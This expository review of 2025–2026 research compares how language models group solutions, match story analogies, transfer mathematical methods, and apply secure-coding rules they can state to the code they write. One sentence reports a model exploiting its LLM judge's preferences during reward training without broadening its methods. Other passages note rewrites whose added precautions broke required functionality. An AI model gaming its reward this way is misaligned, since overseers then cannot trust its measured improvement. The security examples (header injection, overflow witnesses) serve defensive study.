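A program computes each text's embedding separately, without any information about the comparison to come. That one list of numbers has to represent topic, wording, tone and method, and cosine similarity reduces the comparison of two lists to a single number. If two statements about Carnot engines share nearly all their words, a swapped letter hardly changes that number. A language model that receives both statements and a question can compare them directly and work through the physics before answering, but it has to judge each pair separately. For 248 solutions to one problem, that means 30,628 judgments, while the embedding method needs only 248 embeddings.

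Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, tried both methods on the same task. They collected 80 pairs of correct solutions to mathematics problems, and two people judged whether each pair used the same approach. The embeddings were often misleading. In one case, two solutions used the discriminant of a quadratic equation but differed in their algebra, and a third used another method with similar notation. The third solution's embedding was closer to that of one of the first two than those two were to each other. Small rewordings, such as changing y = mx + b to mx − y + b = 0, could leave the embeddings of solutions with the same approach further apart than those of solutions with different approaches.

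GPT-5.2, which read the solutions and grouped them by approach, agreed with the human labels on 85% of the pairs. The two human judges agreed with each other on 64 pairs (80%), and the model disagreed with them on only two of those. Lee and colleagues settled the other 16 pairs themselves, and the model matched their ruling on only six. The model was therefore very reliable on clear cases, and most of its disagreements with the researchers were on pairs that had also divided the human judges. The main conclusions held when Claude Sonnet 5 did the judging.

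Some of this advantage can carry over to embeddings if a model reasons first. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes a search model that can write out its reasoning about a query before embedding it. The model averaged 34.7 on BRIGHT, compared with 28.9 for the best system that did not reason first, and its lead was largest on the theorem tasks. The systems also differed in training, so reasoning may not explain the whole gain. Still, the result fits the view that a quick similarity score can understate what a model can work out.

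### Stories with different characters and the same structure

Psychologists have long used stories to separate structure from surface. Inani, Kabra and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models*, gave models 18 problems that Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus published in 1993. In one, a principal raises his own salary but refuses to raise the teachers' pay, and an angry teacher sets fire to his office. The model must choose the better match from two stories about a sailor who wants leave and a captain who takes a holiday. In the correct one, the captain refuses the sailor leave, and the sailor blows up the captain's cabin in revenge. In the other, the sailor attacks the cabin out of impatience, and the captain then keeps the crew aboard to repair the ship. The two sailor stories have the same characters and most of the same events, but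 the causes differ.

Inani and colleagues gave each model every problem 100 times and switched the order of the two options in half the runs. They also tried a version in which the model first wrote hints for itself about the stories.

| | Direct answer | After writing hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 70.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 65.3% | 74.7% |
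| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 85.4% | 91.5% |
| People | 84.7% | not tested |

Larger models did better than smaller ones, and writing hints helped all four. But embeddings from BERT, a much older model, also picked the right story in 78% of the problems, although the two similarity scores were usually close. In the sailor example, the correct story keeps the events in the same order as the original and the wrong one rearranges them, so a program might choose correctly without representing who caused what. The problems had also been in print for three decades and may have been in the models' training data.

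Models and people also differ in ways that overall accuracy doesn't show. Only GPT-4o mini, when answering directly, tended to do worse on the same stories that people found difficult. Inani and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Lewis and Mitchell, in which the order of the stories made no difference to people, but GPT-4 chose correctly 89% of the time when the right story came first and 61% when it came second.

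*Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, designed so that the wrong option can look more like the original story than the correct one does. The test has 1,096 problems made from short stories that illustrate proverbs, and two stories count as analogous if they illustrate the same proverb. Both the correct and the wrong option may resemble the original on the surface ("near") or not ("far"). Surface resemblance is most misleading when the correct option is far and the wrong option is near. For example, the original story and the wrong option may both be set at work, while the correct option is about a relationship.

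Khojasteh and colleagues tested two models, each with 8 billion weights, on lists of events drawn from the stories. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3 chose correctly on 79% of near analogies and 42% of far ones, and Llama 3.1 on 75% and 41%. Guessing would give 50%, so on the far analogies the reasoning did not help and surface resemblance probably misled the models. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3 scored 52% on both kinds.

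Newer and larger models do much better on these stories. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) kept 872 of them and had models score 20 candidates for how closely each paralleled a given story. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ranked a story with the right proverb above one with a different proverb in about 89% of comparisons. A Llama model with 8 billion weights did so in 45%, slightly worse than guessing. The stories with the right proverb and those with a different one both included near and far stories, so surface similarity alone could not have produced a high score. However, McGovern and colleagues do not report separately how the stronger models did when the right story was far and the wrong one near.

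The same trend appears with pictures. In *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), models chose between an option that repeated the objects in a sample and one that preserved a relation. In one task the relation was number, so the correct match for three red squares was three green circles, not five red squares. In each of three families of open models, the larger model chose the relational match more often than the smaller one, by 30 to 73 percentage points. Three leading models scored at the top of the scale on relations of order but still made mistakes with number.

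### Training on a shared method or a shared topic

The tests so far take a model as it is and ask it to compare things. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, instead trained models on one kind of problem and measured how well they solved another. They crossed two topics, probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting), with two approaches. Invariant reasoning looks for a quantity that stays the same while other things change. Double counting counts the same collection in two ways and equates the results. These simple examples show the four combinations:

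| | Probability | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant reasoning | A gambler with 3 coins bets one at a time on fair tosses and stops at 0 or 10. The average holding stays at 3, so the chance of reaching 10 is 3/10. | Someone writes the numbers 1 to 10 on a board and keeps replacing two of them with their sum. The total stays at 55, so the last number is 55. |
| Double counting | Each of 12 people shakes hands with 5 others. That makes 30 handshakes among 66 possible pairs, so a random pair has shaken hands with probability 5/11. | Each of 12 people shakes hands with 5 others. Counting by person gives 60, which includes every handshake twice, so there were 30. |

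The gambler's problem is a probability problem that uses invariant reasoning. To test a model on problems of this kind, Goudarzi and colleagues trained one copy on combinatorics problems that use invariant reasoning and another on probability problems that use double counting. Neither copy saw a problem of the target kind before the test. The researchers repeated this with each of the four combinations of topic and approach as the target, so every training set served once as the match in approach and once as the match in topic. An unusually good training set therefore could not by itself give either type of match an average advantage.

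The researchers generated 2,000 problems with a language model and used 450 worked solutions for each training run. They trained five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, three times each. Training on the same approach gave higher accuracy than training on the same topic for every model and every target. The advantage ranged from 8.2 percentage points for Gemma 3 to 16.2 for Qwen3, with an average of 10.8. In a second experiment, with 800 problems in number theory and geometry and two other approaches, the average advantage was 14.3 points.

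Most of the models started close to zero. On combinatorics problems that use invariant reasoning, Llama 3 rose from 0.8% to 25.7% after training on problems with the same approach, and to 6.4% after training on problems with the same topic. Some of the improvement may come from learning how to set out an answer, though both kinds of training would teach that. Qwen3 started at 28.8% on these problems, rose to 50.8% after same-approach training, and fell to 22.9% after same-topic training.

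Problems on the same topic nevertheless looked more alike than problems with the same approach. Goudarzi and colleagues matched each target problem with the most similar training problem. In the first experiment, the average similarity of their embeddings was 0.739 for the same topic and 0.705 for the same approach. In the second, the gap was much wider, with 0.727 for the same topic and 0.544 for the same approach. The first experiment is less clear-cut because, for combinatorics problems with invariant reasoning, where the approach helped most, the most similar training problem slightly more often shared the approach. But the second experiment's result is hard to explain by resemblance between the problems.

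It is easier to explain by resemblance between the solutions. The similarity figures cover only the problem statements, but the models trained on worked solutions, and two invariant arguments may well share phrases and an order of steps. A model could have learned a script for such arguments that works across topics, without learning why they are valid. Each training set also contained only one approach, so a model trained on 450 invariant arguments could do well by trying another on every test problem, without recognising that the problem called for it. This might also explain why training on the same topic made Qwen3 worse, if it then used double counting on problems that didn't suit it.

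### From drawing a distinction to acting on it

A good score on a properly crossed sorting test shows that a model can draw the tested distinction, at least when asked. GPT-5.2 grouped mathematical solutions as people do, which it could not have done by responding only to their wording. A poor score is harder to interpret because models, like students, may have information that they don't use in their answers. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) reports that the middle layers of language models separate analogous stories from others increasingly well, yet the models often fail to apply a relation to a new case.

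A model that sorts problems perfectly may still not act on the distinction when it does other work. Asking a model to group problems by their solutions tells it what to look for, and ordinary tasks seldom include such a hint. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) gives an example from school mathematics. OpenAI's o3 solved every problem in a selection from an international test on which 15-year-olds averaged 41%. The five models in the review did less well on problems that require a check against the real world, such as noticing that a school cannot hire half a bus. The reviewers think that prompting the models to make such checks would probably improve their results, which suggests that the models often lacked the habit of checking.

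Lee and colleagues found a similar gap when they tried to train a model to use more varied approaches. They used the judge that had agreed well with people to supply the reward, but the model learned to exploit the judge's preferences without broadening its methods.

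## Tests that compare the rules a model can state with the code it writes

To learn whether a model acts on what it knows, researchers have to test the same model on both the rules it can state and the code it writes. Secure programming suits this comparison because experts have written down many of its rules and researchers can test a finished program by attacking it. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, made the comparison with a framework called KAUGE. They quizzed models on secure-coding rules, ran and attacked the code the models wrote, and checked whether that code contained the defence the rules call for.

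The four main systems were modest. Qwen2.5-14B is an open model with 14 billion weights, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini is a small OpenAI model for programming. SafeCoder and PurpCodeRL are versions of Qwen2.5-14B with added security training. SafeCoder was fine-tuned on examples, and PurpCodeRL was trained with reinforcement learning.

### A quiz on secure-coding rules

The quiz has 6,382 questions about 456 rules. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes advice on web security, is the source of 218 rules. The other 238 come from SEI's standards for C and C++, which include the overflow rule INT30-C. A language model wrote the questions, and a second one discarded any that were unclear or had no definite answer. The questions cover what a rule requires, why breaking it creates a vulnerability, how to follow it, and whether it applies to a given situation. In one, a web server returns another user's profile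 without a permission check, and the model being tested must decide whether the cause is unsanitised input or a missing authorisation check.

All four systems did well, averaging 93.7% to 96.5% on the web rules, 86.6% to 91.1% on the C rules and 86.2% to 89.2% on the C++ rules. On the C and C++ rules, every system did worst at the questions about why a violation is dangerous. A programmer needs this knowledge to spot an unfamiliar case such as malloc(len + 1). The evidence for this weakness is weaker than it looks, though, because three of the four systems share a base model, and the questions about causes had different formats from the rest, which may have made them harder.

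A person who reviewed 100 of the questions agreed with the official answer to 93, so scores in the mid-90s may be about as high as any system could get. The reviewer thought 84 of the questions tested the rule they were meant to test.

Patir and colleagues argue that such high scores cannot come from guessing or from matching surface patterns. The scores do rule out guessing, but surface matching is harder to exclude. In the question about the profile, the answer "missing authorization check" nearly repeats the words "without a permission check", so a model could choose it on wording alone. Mestre and colleagues addressed this in their physics test by including wrong answers that resembled the model problem, but Patir and colleagues report no such control. Their quiz shows that models can recognise and explain security rules when a question points to them, which is one of the weaker senses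 of "knowing" a rule.

### Running the code and attacking it

Patir and colleagues tested the models' coding with two existing benchmarks. In CWEval, a model completes a single function from a description that involves a risky operation but does not mention security. Its 119 tasks span five programming languages and cover 31 weaknesses from MITRE's catalogue. In BaxBench, a model writes the whole server side of a web application. Its 392 tasks consist of 28 applications, each to be written in 14 programming frameworks.

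Both benchmarks combine functional tests, which check that a program does what the task requires, with exploit tests, which check that specific attacks on it fail. Each system tried every task once, and Patir and colleagues calculated three scores:

pass@1 = working programs / all tasks

secure-pass@1 = working programs that resist the exploits / all tasks

secure@pass1 = working programs that resist the exploits / working programs

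On CWEval, Qwen2.5-14B passed the functional tests on 82 of 119 tasks (68.9%). Of those 82 working programs, 49 (59.8%) also passed the exploit tests, so they were secure at least against the benchmark's attacks. The other 33 worked but were exploitable. The model therefore passed both sets of tests on 41.2% of all tasks (its secure-pass@1 score).

The last of the three scores excludes programs that don't work, which can make a method look better than it is. This happens with recursive criticism and improvement, in which a model looks for faults in its own draft and then rewrites it. The table compares this method with other ways of using GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini on CWEval. The numbers of tasks are calculated from the published percentages.

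| | Working programs (of 119) | Working and secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 101 | 72 | 71.3% |
| Reminder about security | 98 | 86 | 87.8% |
| Self-criticism | 71 | 68 | 95.8% |
| File system and command line | 115 | 109 | 94.8% |

After self-criticism, only 3 programs worked but were exploitable, compared with 29 after a plain request. But the model also produced 30 fewer working programs, a drop too large to be chance. The share of programs that were both working and secure fell from 60.5% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

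In two of the rewrites, the model took a precaution that is sensible in general but stopped the program from doing its job. One task called for the output of ls -l, a command that lists files, and the danger was that an attacker could slip in a second command. Qwen2.5-14B's program read the directory without using the command, which blocked the attack but no longer gave the required output. In another task, the danger was a predictable starting value in an encryption method called CBC. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini switched to a more modern method, and the software at the other end, which expected CBC, could no longer decrypt the message.

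### Reminders, hints and security training

A simple reminder about security did much less harm to GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. On CWEval, 20 tasks went from failing the exploit test to passing it, and 6 went from passing to failing. Most of the gains were in programs that had already worked. Qwen2.5-14B gained only two tasks, so the reminder seems to help mainly when a model is already close to a good solution.

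When Patir and colleagues used a more specific reminder that named the rules relevant to each task, the share of working code that was secure rose by an average of 12.4 percentage points across the two benchmarks. But the joint score fell by 1.1 points, again because less of the code worked.

Other researchers have had more success with specific hints. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that naming a likely type of weakness was often enough to elicit safe code. The hint didn't describe the weakness or its remedy, so the researchers concluded that it activated knowledge the model already had. Randomly chosen hints sometimes worked when they happened to be relevant, but much less reliably. This suggests that the models often failed only to recognize that a particular rule applied. *Applying Security by Design at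 the Point of Execution* (2026) describes small trials, of 28 BaxBench applications each, in which explicit security requirements produced results comparable to those from a reminder that no ordinary user could write, because it was written to match the exploit tests.

Stronger models also seem better able to use a general reminder about security without breaking their code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents, which are models that can read files and run programs as they work. They added one sentence to the request telling the agent to follow best practices for security and avoid common vulnerabilities. Agents that used Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 then scored substantially better on web applications, and the score counted only applications that also passed the functional tests.

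Security training had mixed effects in the KAUGE study. On CWEval, the original model had a joint score of 41.2%, compared with 40.3% for SafeCoder and 30.3% for PurpCodeRL. PurpCodeRL produced far fewer working programs than the original model, but about the same share of them were secure. On BaxBench, the original model had a joint score of 3.8%, PurpCodeRL 4.6% and SafeCoder 8.4%, although an appendix gives SafeCoder's score as 4.8%. Neither kind of training noticeably improved the quiz results. These results cover two methods on one fairly small model, so they don't establish what security training could achieve, but they show that it can fail to make a model better at writing secure code.

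### Checking for the expected defence

A program may resist an attack for reasons that have nothing to do with the relevant rule, or apply the rule and still fall to the attack. To separate these cases, Patir and colleagues had two language models, GPT-5-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, work out which secure-coding rules would block each exploit. The result was a formula for each of 176 exploits. If rules A and B would stop an attack together, and rule C would stop it alone, the formula is

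(A and B) or C

The two models then judged whether each working program followed enough of the rules to satisfy the formula, and GPT-5-nano settled their disagreements. This gives four possible outcomes for a working program:

| | The exploit fails | The exploit succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Judges find the expected defence | Principled success | Compliant but vulnerable |
| Judges do not find it | Secure by other means | Actuation failure |

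Principled success was the most common outcome, especially where a weakness has one standard remedy. In a login task, for example, SafeCoder passed the username and password to the database as separate values, so neither could run as part of a command. In an actuation failure, the program contains no relevant defence. SafeCoder produced one when it wrote code that copied a user's text straight into a web page, which lets an attacker insert a script that runs in other people's browsers. According to Patir and colleagues, the model could identify and explain the missing precaution.

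The compliant but vulnerable programs bear most directly on the difference between style and discipline. One of them concerns the headers at the start of a web server's reply, which occupy one line each. Suppose a program copies a user's preferred language into a header, and an attacker submits "en", then a line break, then "Set-Cookie: session=1234". The browser receives two headers:

```
Content-Language: en
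Set-Cookie: session=1234
```

The attacker has now set a cookie, a piece of data that the browser stores and sends back to the site. When SafeCoder wrote a function that sets headers, it included two precautions. The function accepted only certain types of header, and it checked the value supplied by the user. But it checked whether the value could be encoded as UTF-8, the usual way of turning text into bytes. Line breaks are perfectly good UTF-8, so the attacker's text passed. In simplified Python, the check that SafeCoder wrote and the one it needed look like this:

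```python
value.encode("utf-8")                # SafeCoder's check

if "\r" in value or "\n" in value:   # the check it needed
    raise ValueError("line break in header")
```

In a header, \r and \n are the two characters that make up a line break. Like the null check in read_values, SafeCoder's check is a real precaution against a different failure. The underlying principle is that the user's text must not be able to end the header, and neither of SafeCoder's precautions addresses this.

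Patir and colleagues put much of the blame on the rules. "Validate input" does not tell a programmer which property to validate, and the judges gave SafeCoder credit because it had validated one. The complaint is fair, but experts work from the same rule and can tell which property to validate because they know what the attack does. In the quiz, the systems did worst on questions about the reasons for the rules, although that result concerned the rules for C and C++.

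The models that judge the programs can make much the same mistake as the model that wrote them, by giving credit for a check because it looks like validation. A person reviewed the judges' decisions on 100 programs and rejected about a fifth of those that credited a program with following a rule. Some programs counted as compliant may therefore be failures. The formulas were somewhat better. The reviewer confirmed that 87 of 100 included a defence that would work, and found a necessary rule missing from 12.

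Across all the systems and methods, the judges found 287 cases of compliant but vulnerable code and 1,100 of code that was secure by other means. Some of the code in the larger group was secure by design rather than by luck. In one case, an agent built on GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini wrote a program that unpacks files from an archive. A file's name could lead outside the intended folder, so the program worked out where each file would end up and refused any destination outside that folder. The judges marked this as non-compliant because the formula specified a different defence. Yet Patir and colleagues recommend much the same technique elsewhere in their paper, and most experts would count it as principled.

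In BaxBench, the protection often came from the framework, because some frameworks clean up file paths or check permissions before the model's own code runs. A model that has learned this can rely on it, much as an expert relies on calloc to check for overflow, but a passing test does not show that the model has learned it.

An exploit may also fail because it was not thorough enough. The system in *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) generated its own exploits for the BaxBench applications and marked more than twice as many solutions as insecure as the original exploits did. In 11 of the 28 applications, it tested for the same vulnerability as BaxBench but more thoroughly, for example by trying more ways to attack. The researchers audited all 71 of its tests and found one unsound. Unlike BaxBench, it did not explicitly check for passwords stored as plain text, so "secure" in either benchmark means only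 that the benchmark's own attacks failed.

### What the gap measures

Patir and colleagues subtract the joint score from the quiz score and call the result the knowledge-actuation gap, their version of the knowledge-application gap. They report a gap of 47.9 points on CWEval and 72.9 on BaxBench. But their published scores for nine combinations of system and method give average gaps of about 39 and 72 points, and the paper does not explain the difference.

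The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the quiz and the coding tests have different scales. Many of the quiz questions have two possible answers, so a model that knows 72% of those answers and guesses the rest will score 86%. Guessing doesn't help in writing a program, where one mistake can make the whole program wrong. If a program has to get five things right, and a model gets each right 90% of the time with independent mistakes, the whole program will be right 0.9^5, or about 59%, of the time. A model that scored 90% on the quiz could therefore show a gap of 31 points even if it applied each rule as reliably as it answered questions about it.

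The joint score also counts programs that fail for reasons unrelated to security. Separating these failures changes the picture, particularly on BaxBench. These are the results for plain requests:

| | Working and secure | Working but exploitable | Not working |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval, Qwen2.5-14B | 41.2% | 27.7% | 31.1% |
| CWEval, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 60.5% | 24.4% | 15.1% |
| BaxBench, Qwen2.5-14B | 3.8% | 9.0% | 87.2% |
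| BaxBench, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 34.2% | 18.4% | 47.4% |

Most of the BaxBench gap reflects the difficulty of building a working web application, and some of it may come from the test set-up. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini produced no working application in Rust by any method. When the researchers gave it a file system and a command line, its success rate fell from 32% to zero in Ruby but rose in most other languages. Patir and colleagues counted missing evaluations as failures, which may explain these zeros. The "working but exploitable" column, which ranges from 9% to 28%, is a better measure of neglected security rules.

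Models that do better on the quiz tend to write more secure code. Patir and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.71 across ten models between the quiz score and the joint score on CWEval. On BaxBench the correlation was 0.63, which could just barely be due to chance. But nine of the ten models scored between 88.2% and 92.3% on the quiz, while their joint scores on CWEval ranged from 29.4% to 60.5%. GPT-5-nano and Qwen2.5-14B were a tenth of a point apart on the quiz and nearly 18 points apart on the code they wrote. More capable models may simply be better at both, so the correlation doesn't show that knowing the rules makes the code secure.

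The strongest evidence against a large, fixed gap is that better tools nearly closed it for one model on one benchmark. Giving GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini a file system and a command line raised its joint score on CWEval from 60.5% to 91.6%, close to its quiz score of 92.3%. Patir and colleagues attribute this to better software construction, and the number of programs that did not work fell from 18 to 4. But the number that worked and were exploitable also fell, from 29 to 6, though nobody told the model which exploits had succeeded. Since the model itself had not changed, many of its earlier errors look like failures of performance rather than competence. The tools helped less on BaxBench, where the joint score rose from 34.2% to 41.8%. *AutoBaxBuilder* also reports only a slight improvement from agent tools on these applications.

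A fairer measure of the gap would test whether a model knows the specific rule its program broke. KAUGE compares an average over hundreds of rules with an average over tasks, so a model could know 90% of the rules and fail mostly on tasks that depend on the other 10%. Sun and colleagues come closer to a matched comparison. They found that agents that had written unsafe C or C++ code could name the flaw in 69.9% of later reviews.

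### Results from newer models

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) ran CWEval on 32 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash from the summer of 2026. Each model wrote 100 programs for every task, from prompts that did not mention security. The study did not quiz the models. Its main measure is the share of programs that work but are exploitable, as in the middle column of the table above.

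That share fell from about 30% for GPT-4o to 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the lowest among the newest flagship models. It was 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, hardly better than for Gemini 1.5 Pro two years earlier, although the newer model wrote far more secure, working code. Every family of models improved on its earliest version by at least one measure, but none closed the gap. CWEval is older than most of these models, so some of the improvement may come from the models having seen its tasks in training.

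The gap was smaller when Santos de Moura and colleagues considered 50 attempts at each task and counted a success if at least one program worked and was secure. This is a much more generous test. If only 2 of a model's 100 programs for a task meet that standard, a single attempt succeeds 2% of the time. The chance that a random 50 of the 100 include at least one of them is

1 − (50 × 49) / (100 × 99) ≈ 75%

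A model may be able to write the secure version of a program and still seldom write it. For a user who accepts the first answer, the relevant measure is how often a single attempt is secure.

The attack that defeated SafeCoder's header function also defeated every other model except OpenAI's. GPT-5 protected more than half of its working programs, and GPT-5.6 Sol protected a smaller share. When Santos de Moura and colleagues inspected the failures, they found code that checked the header's type but then used its value with the line breaks still in it. Most models also wrote code vulnerable to log injection, in which an attacker forges a log entry by putting a line break into text that the program logs. One rule prevents both attacks: text that goes into a format with one item per line must not contain line breaks. Few tasks cover each weakness, so the exact failure rates mean little, but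 models from seven families left out the same simple step.

Newer models sometimes introduced a weakness that older ones had avoided. In one task, a program has to search a text for a pattern supplied by the user. The older models used a plain text search. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the pattern as a regular expression, a compact notation for describing many possible strings. That makes the program more flexible, and an experienced reader might well take it for the more expert solution. But some regular expressions take an enormous amount of time to match, and an attacker can supply one to tie up the machine.

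The programming language also made a large difference. Across all 32 models, 73% of working Go programs that verified a signed login token did so insecurely, compared with 4% in Python. The usual error was to accept a token without specifying which signature algorithm it had to use, and the Python library requires the programmer to name one. Python did badly on another task, loading data in the YAML format. The prompt imported an unsafe loader, most models used it, and 80% of the working programs were insecure. In JavaScript, where the loader is safe by default, none of the working programs were insecure.

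## Memory safety in code that models write

Exploit tests try only particular attacks, whereas a solver can consider every possible input at once. A solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions. Blain and Noiseux used the solver Z3 to look for faults in their 3,500 programs. They wrote 500 requests, a hundred in each of five areas: memory allocation, integer arithmetic, authentication, cryptography and the handling of untrusted input. One request asks for a C function that reads n integers and returns them in a newly allocated array, the same job that read_values does badly.

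### How a solver finds the fault

Blain and Noiseux's analysis tool, COBALT, first scans a program for suspicious patterns, such as a call to malloc whose size is an unchecked product. It then asks Z3 whether any n satisfies

4n mod 2^32 < n

where "mod 2^32" stands for the wrapping. Multiplying a whole number by 4 never makes it smaller, so if some n satisfies the condition, the product must have wrapped.

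Z3 treats n as 32 unknown bits. Multiplying by 4 moves every bit two places to the left, and the two leftmost bits fall off the end. The solver tries values for some bits, works out what they imply for the others, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Here it needs a 1 among the two bits that fall off. Setting one of those and the last bit gives

```
 n = 01000000 00000000 00000000 00000001
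4n = 00000000 00000000 00000000 00000100
```

The second number is smaller, so Z3 returns n = 2^30 + 1 as a witness, an input that triggers the fault. Z3 can also prove that no witness exists. If the program first rejects every n above 2^30 − 1, as the SIZE_MAX comparison does, the two leftmost bits of n are always 0. Multiplying n by 4 then loses no bits, so 4n is never less than n, and Z3 reports that the condition has no solution.

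A witness is limited evidence about the whole program. As Blain and Noiseux describe the method, n can take any value, so Z3 gives the same answer for every unguarded n × 4, whatever the rest of the program does. COBALT's pattern rules decide whether a guard is present, so for this fault they largely determine which programs are flagged. Blain and Noiseux also tested seven findings by running code. Six failed as predicted, four of them with memory errors, and Python blocked the seventh.

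COBALT flagged 55.8% of the programs overall, but the rate varied widely across the five areas. It was 87% for integer arithmetic, 67% for memory allocation and 25% for cryptography. The rate varied less between models, from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. Of the roughly 1,950 flagged programs, 1,055 came with a proof from the solver, and the others only matched a pattern.

These figures warrant caution. Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, the company whose tool they used, and they also report that six competing tools together missed 88 of 90 proven faults. Some of those misses may reflect the 32-bit assumption behind the proofs, since a tool that assumes a 64-bit machine is unlikely to flag the malloc line. Blain and Noiseux also did not test the strongest models of the time, such as Claude Opus, though they expected their findings to hold for them.

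### Reminders and self-review

In a smaller experiment, Blain and Noiseux gave each of five models 50 requests with an added instruction to follow good security practice and guard against integer overflow. COBALT flagged 152 of the 250 programs (60.8%), compared with 162 (64.8%) without the instruction. Mistral Large improved by 12 percentage points and Llama 3.3 got 2 points worse. The rate for memory allocation hardly changed for any model, although the instruction mentioned integer overflow, the fault COBALT was checking for.

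Blain and Noiseux conclude that the models learned the unguarded pattern too thoroughly for an instruction to override it. That may be true of these models, but it is not true of models in general, since a reminder helped GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini substantially in the KAUGE study. The checker could also explain part of the result. A model might respond to the instruction by writing code that rejects any n above ten thousand or calls calloc. Both can be safe, but Blain and Noiseux do not say whether COBALT's rules would accept either as a guard.

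Blain and Noiseux also gave 89 proven faulty programs back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models recognized 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable. Mistral Large recognized all 17 of its own, and GPT-4o recognized 12 of 18. Blain and Noiseux infer that the models have the knowledge but fail to use it when they write code.

The inference is plausible and fits the knowledge-application gap in KAUGE, but the experiment cannot establish it because every program in it was faulty. A reviewer that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. Distinguishing knowledge from general suspicion would have required including safe programs and counting the false alarms.

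### A comparison with human programmers

Blain and Noiseux had no human-written programs for comparison. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) compared 7,223 C++ programs by three open models with 1,695 by people, all written for the same 851 programming-contest tasks. They ran the programs with sanitizers, which are checks that a compiler adds to a program to report invalid memory accesses and signed integer overflows.

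Among programs that ran at least one test, the sanitizers reported a violation in 15.5% of the models' programs and 4.3% of the people's. After allowing for differences between tasks and for how many tests each program passed, Mahmud and colleagues estimated that a model's program had about twice the odds of a violation as a person's. Integer overflows were about eight times as common in the models' code. People's programs more often had one major type of fault, reading past the end of an array.

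The comparison somewhat favours the people, because contest judges had already accepted their programs, while the models' programs were unselected first attempts. Three quarters of the people's programs passed every test, compared with 19% of the models'. Among programs that passed every test, the order reversed, with violations in 1.8% of the models' programs and 3.6% of the people's. But so few of the models' programs passed that the ones that did were probably for easier tasks.

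Mahmud and colleagues also ran ESBMC, a formal checker that, like COBALT, lets the input take any value. It reached a verdict on only two fifths of the programs. Of the programs with a verdict, it reported a fault in 56.9% of those written by models and 60.1% of those written by people. Many of these faults occur only with inputs that the contest rules out. For example, ESBMC reported a fault in a program that computes n − 1 because n might be −2,147,483,648, the smallest number an int can usually hold. In another program, a counter overflowed in real tests after about two billion rounds of a loop, but ESBMC missed the fault because it followed each loop for only ten rounds.

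A formal checker that can assume any input will flag a lot of ordinary code, whoever wrote it. Blain and Noiseux's 55.8% figure therefore shows that the models often leave out a guard, but not that they do so more often than people do. The sanitizer results are better evidence for that comparison, and they suggest that these three models were less careful than the people who solved the contest problems.

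Examples of clean code did not clearly help. Mahmud and colleagues included two human solutions with no known faults in the prompt for 100 of the tasks. Sanitizer violations fell from 16.8% to 12.9%. This drop could easily be due to chance, but the test was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

Feedback about specific faults seems to help more, although the best evidence for this is flawed. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025) gave five open models 1,404 programming requests and checked the code against a list of insecure patterns. On requests related to CWE-680, the weakness in the malloc line, 31% to 43% of the first attempts were insecure. The researchers then showed each model the weaknesses detected in its code and asked for a revision. After three rounds, the secure share across all requests had risen from 70.7% to 79.4%. But they used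 the same detector for the feedback and the final score, and they didn't test whether the revised code still worked. A model could therefore have improved its score by removing the pattern the detector recognized without fixing the underlying weakness.

None of these models is recent. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that some newer models did better on CWEval, although that benchmark also covers weaknesses other than memory faults. Other evidence on newer models comes from Rust.

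### What Rust's compiler enforces

C programmers have to decide for themselves when to free memory, whereas Rust's compiler settles much of this through ownership. Each value has a single owner, usually a variable, and the program frees the value when its owner goes out of scope. Assigning the value to another variable normally moves the ownership, after which the compiler rejects any use of the old variable. Other code can borrow the value through references, either any number that only read it or a single one that can change it, and no reference may outlive the owner. The compiler checks all this before the program runs. Here is a program that it rejects:

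```rust
let mut first: &str = "";
{
    let line = String::from("hello");
    first = &line;
}                        // the program frees line here
println!("{first}");     // first would point to freed memory
```

The equivalent C program compiles, then reads memory it has already released. A programmer who understood the problem would make `first` a `String` so that it owns its text. But there are also ways to silence the compiler. One is to read the text through a raw pointer to `line`, which carries no record of ownership. Rust allows this only in code marked `unsafe`, where the programmer, not the compiler, must guarantee memory safety for certain operations, including these reads. The program would then compile, but with the same bug as the C program. Another way is to call `Box::leak`, which needs no `unsafe` block but wastes memory by keeping the text until the program ends.

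Unsafe Rust code can be good code. Any call to a C library needs it, and Rust's standard library uses it heavily. An unsafe block is a surface feature, like the overflow check in C, and what matters is whether the guarantee it depends on holds.

### How often models turn to unsafe code

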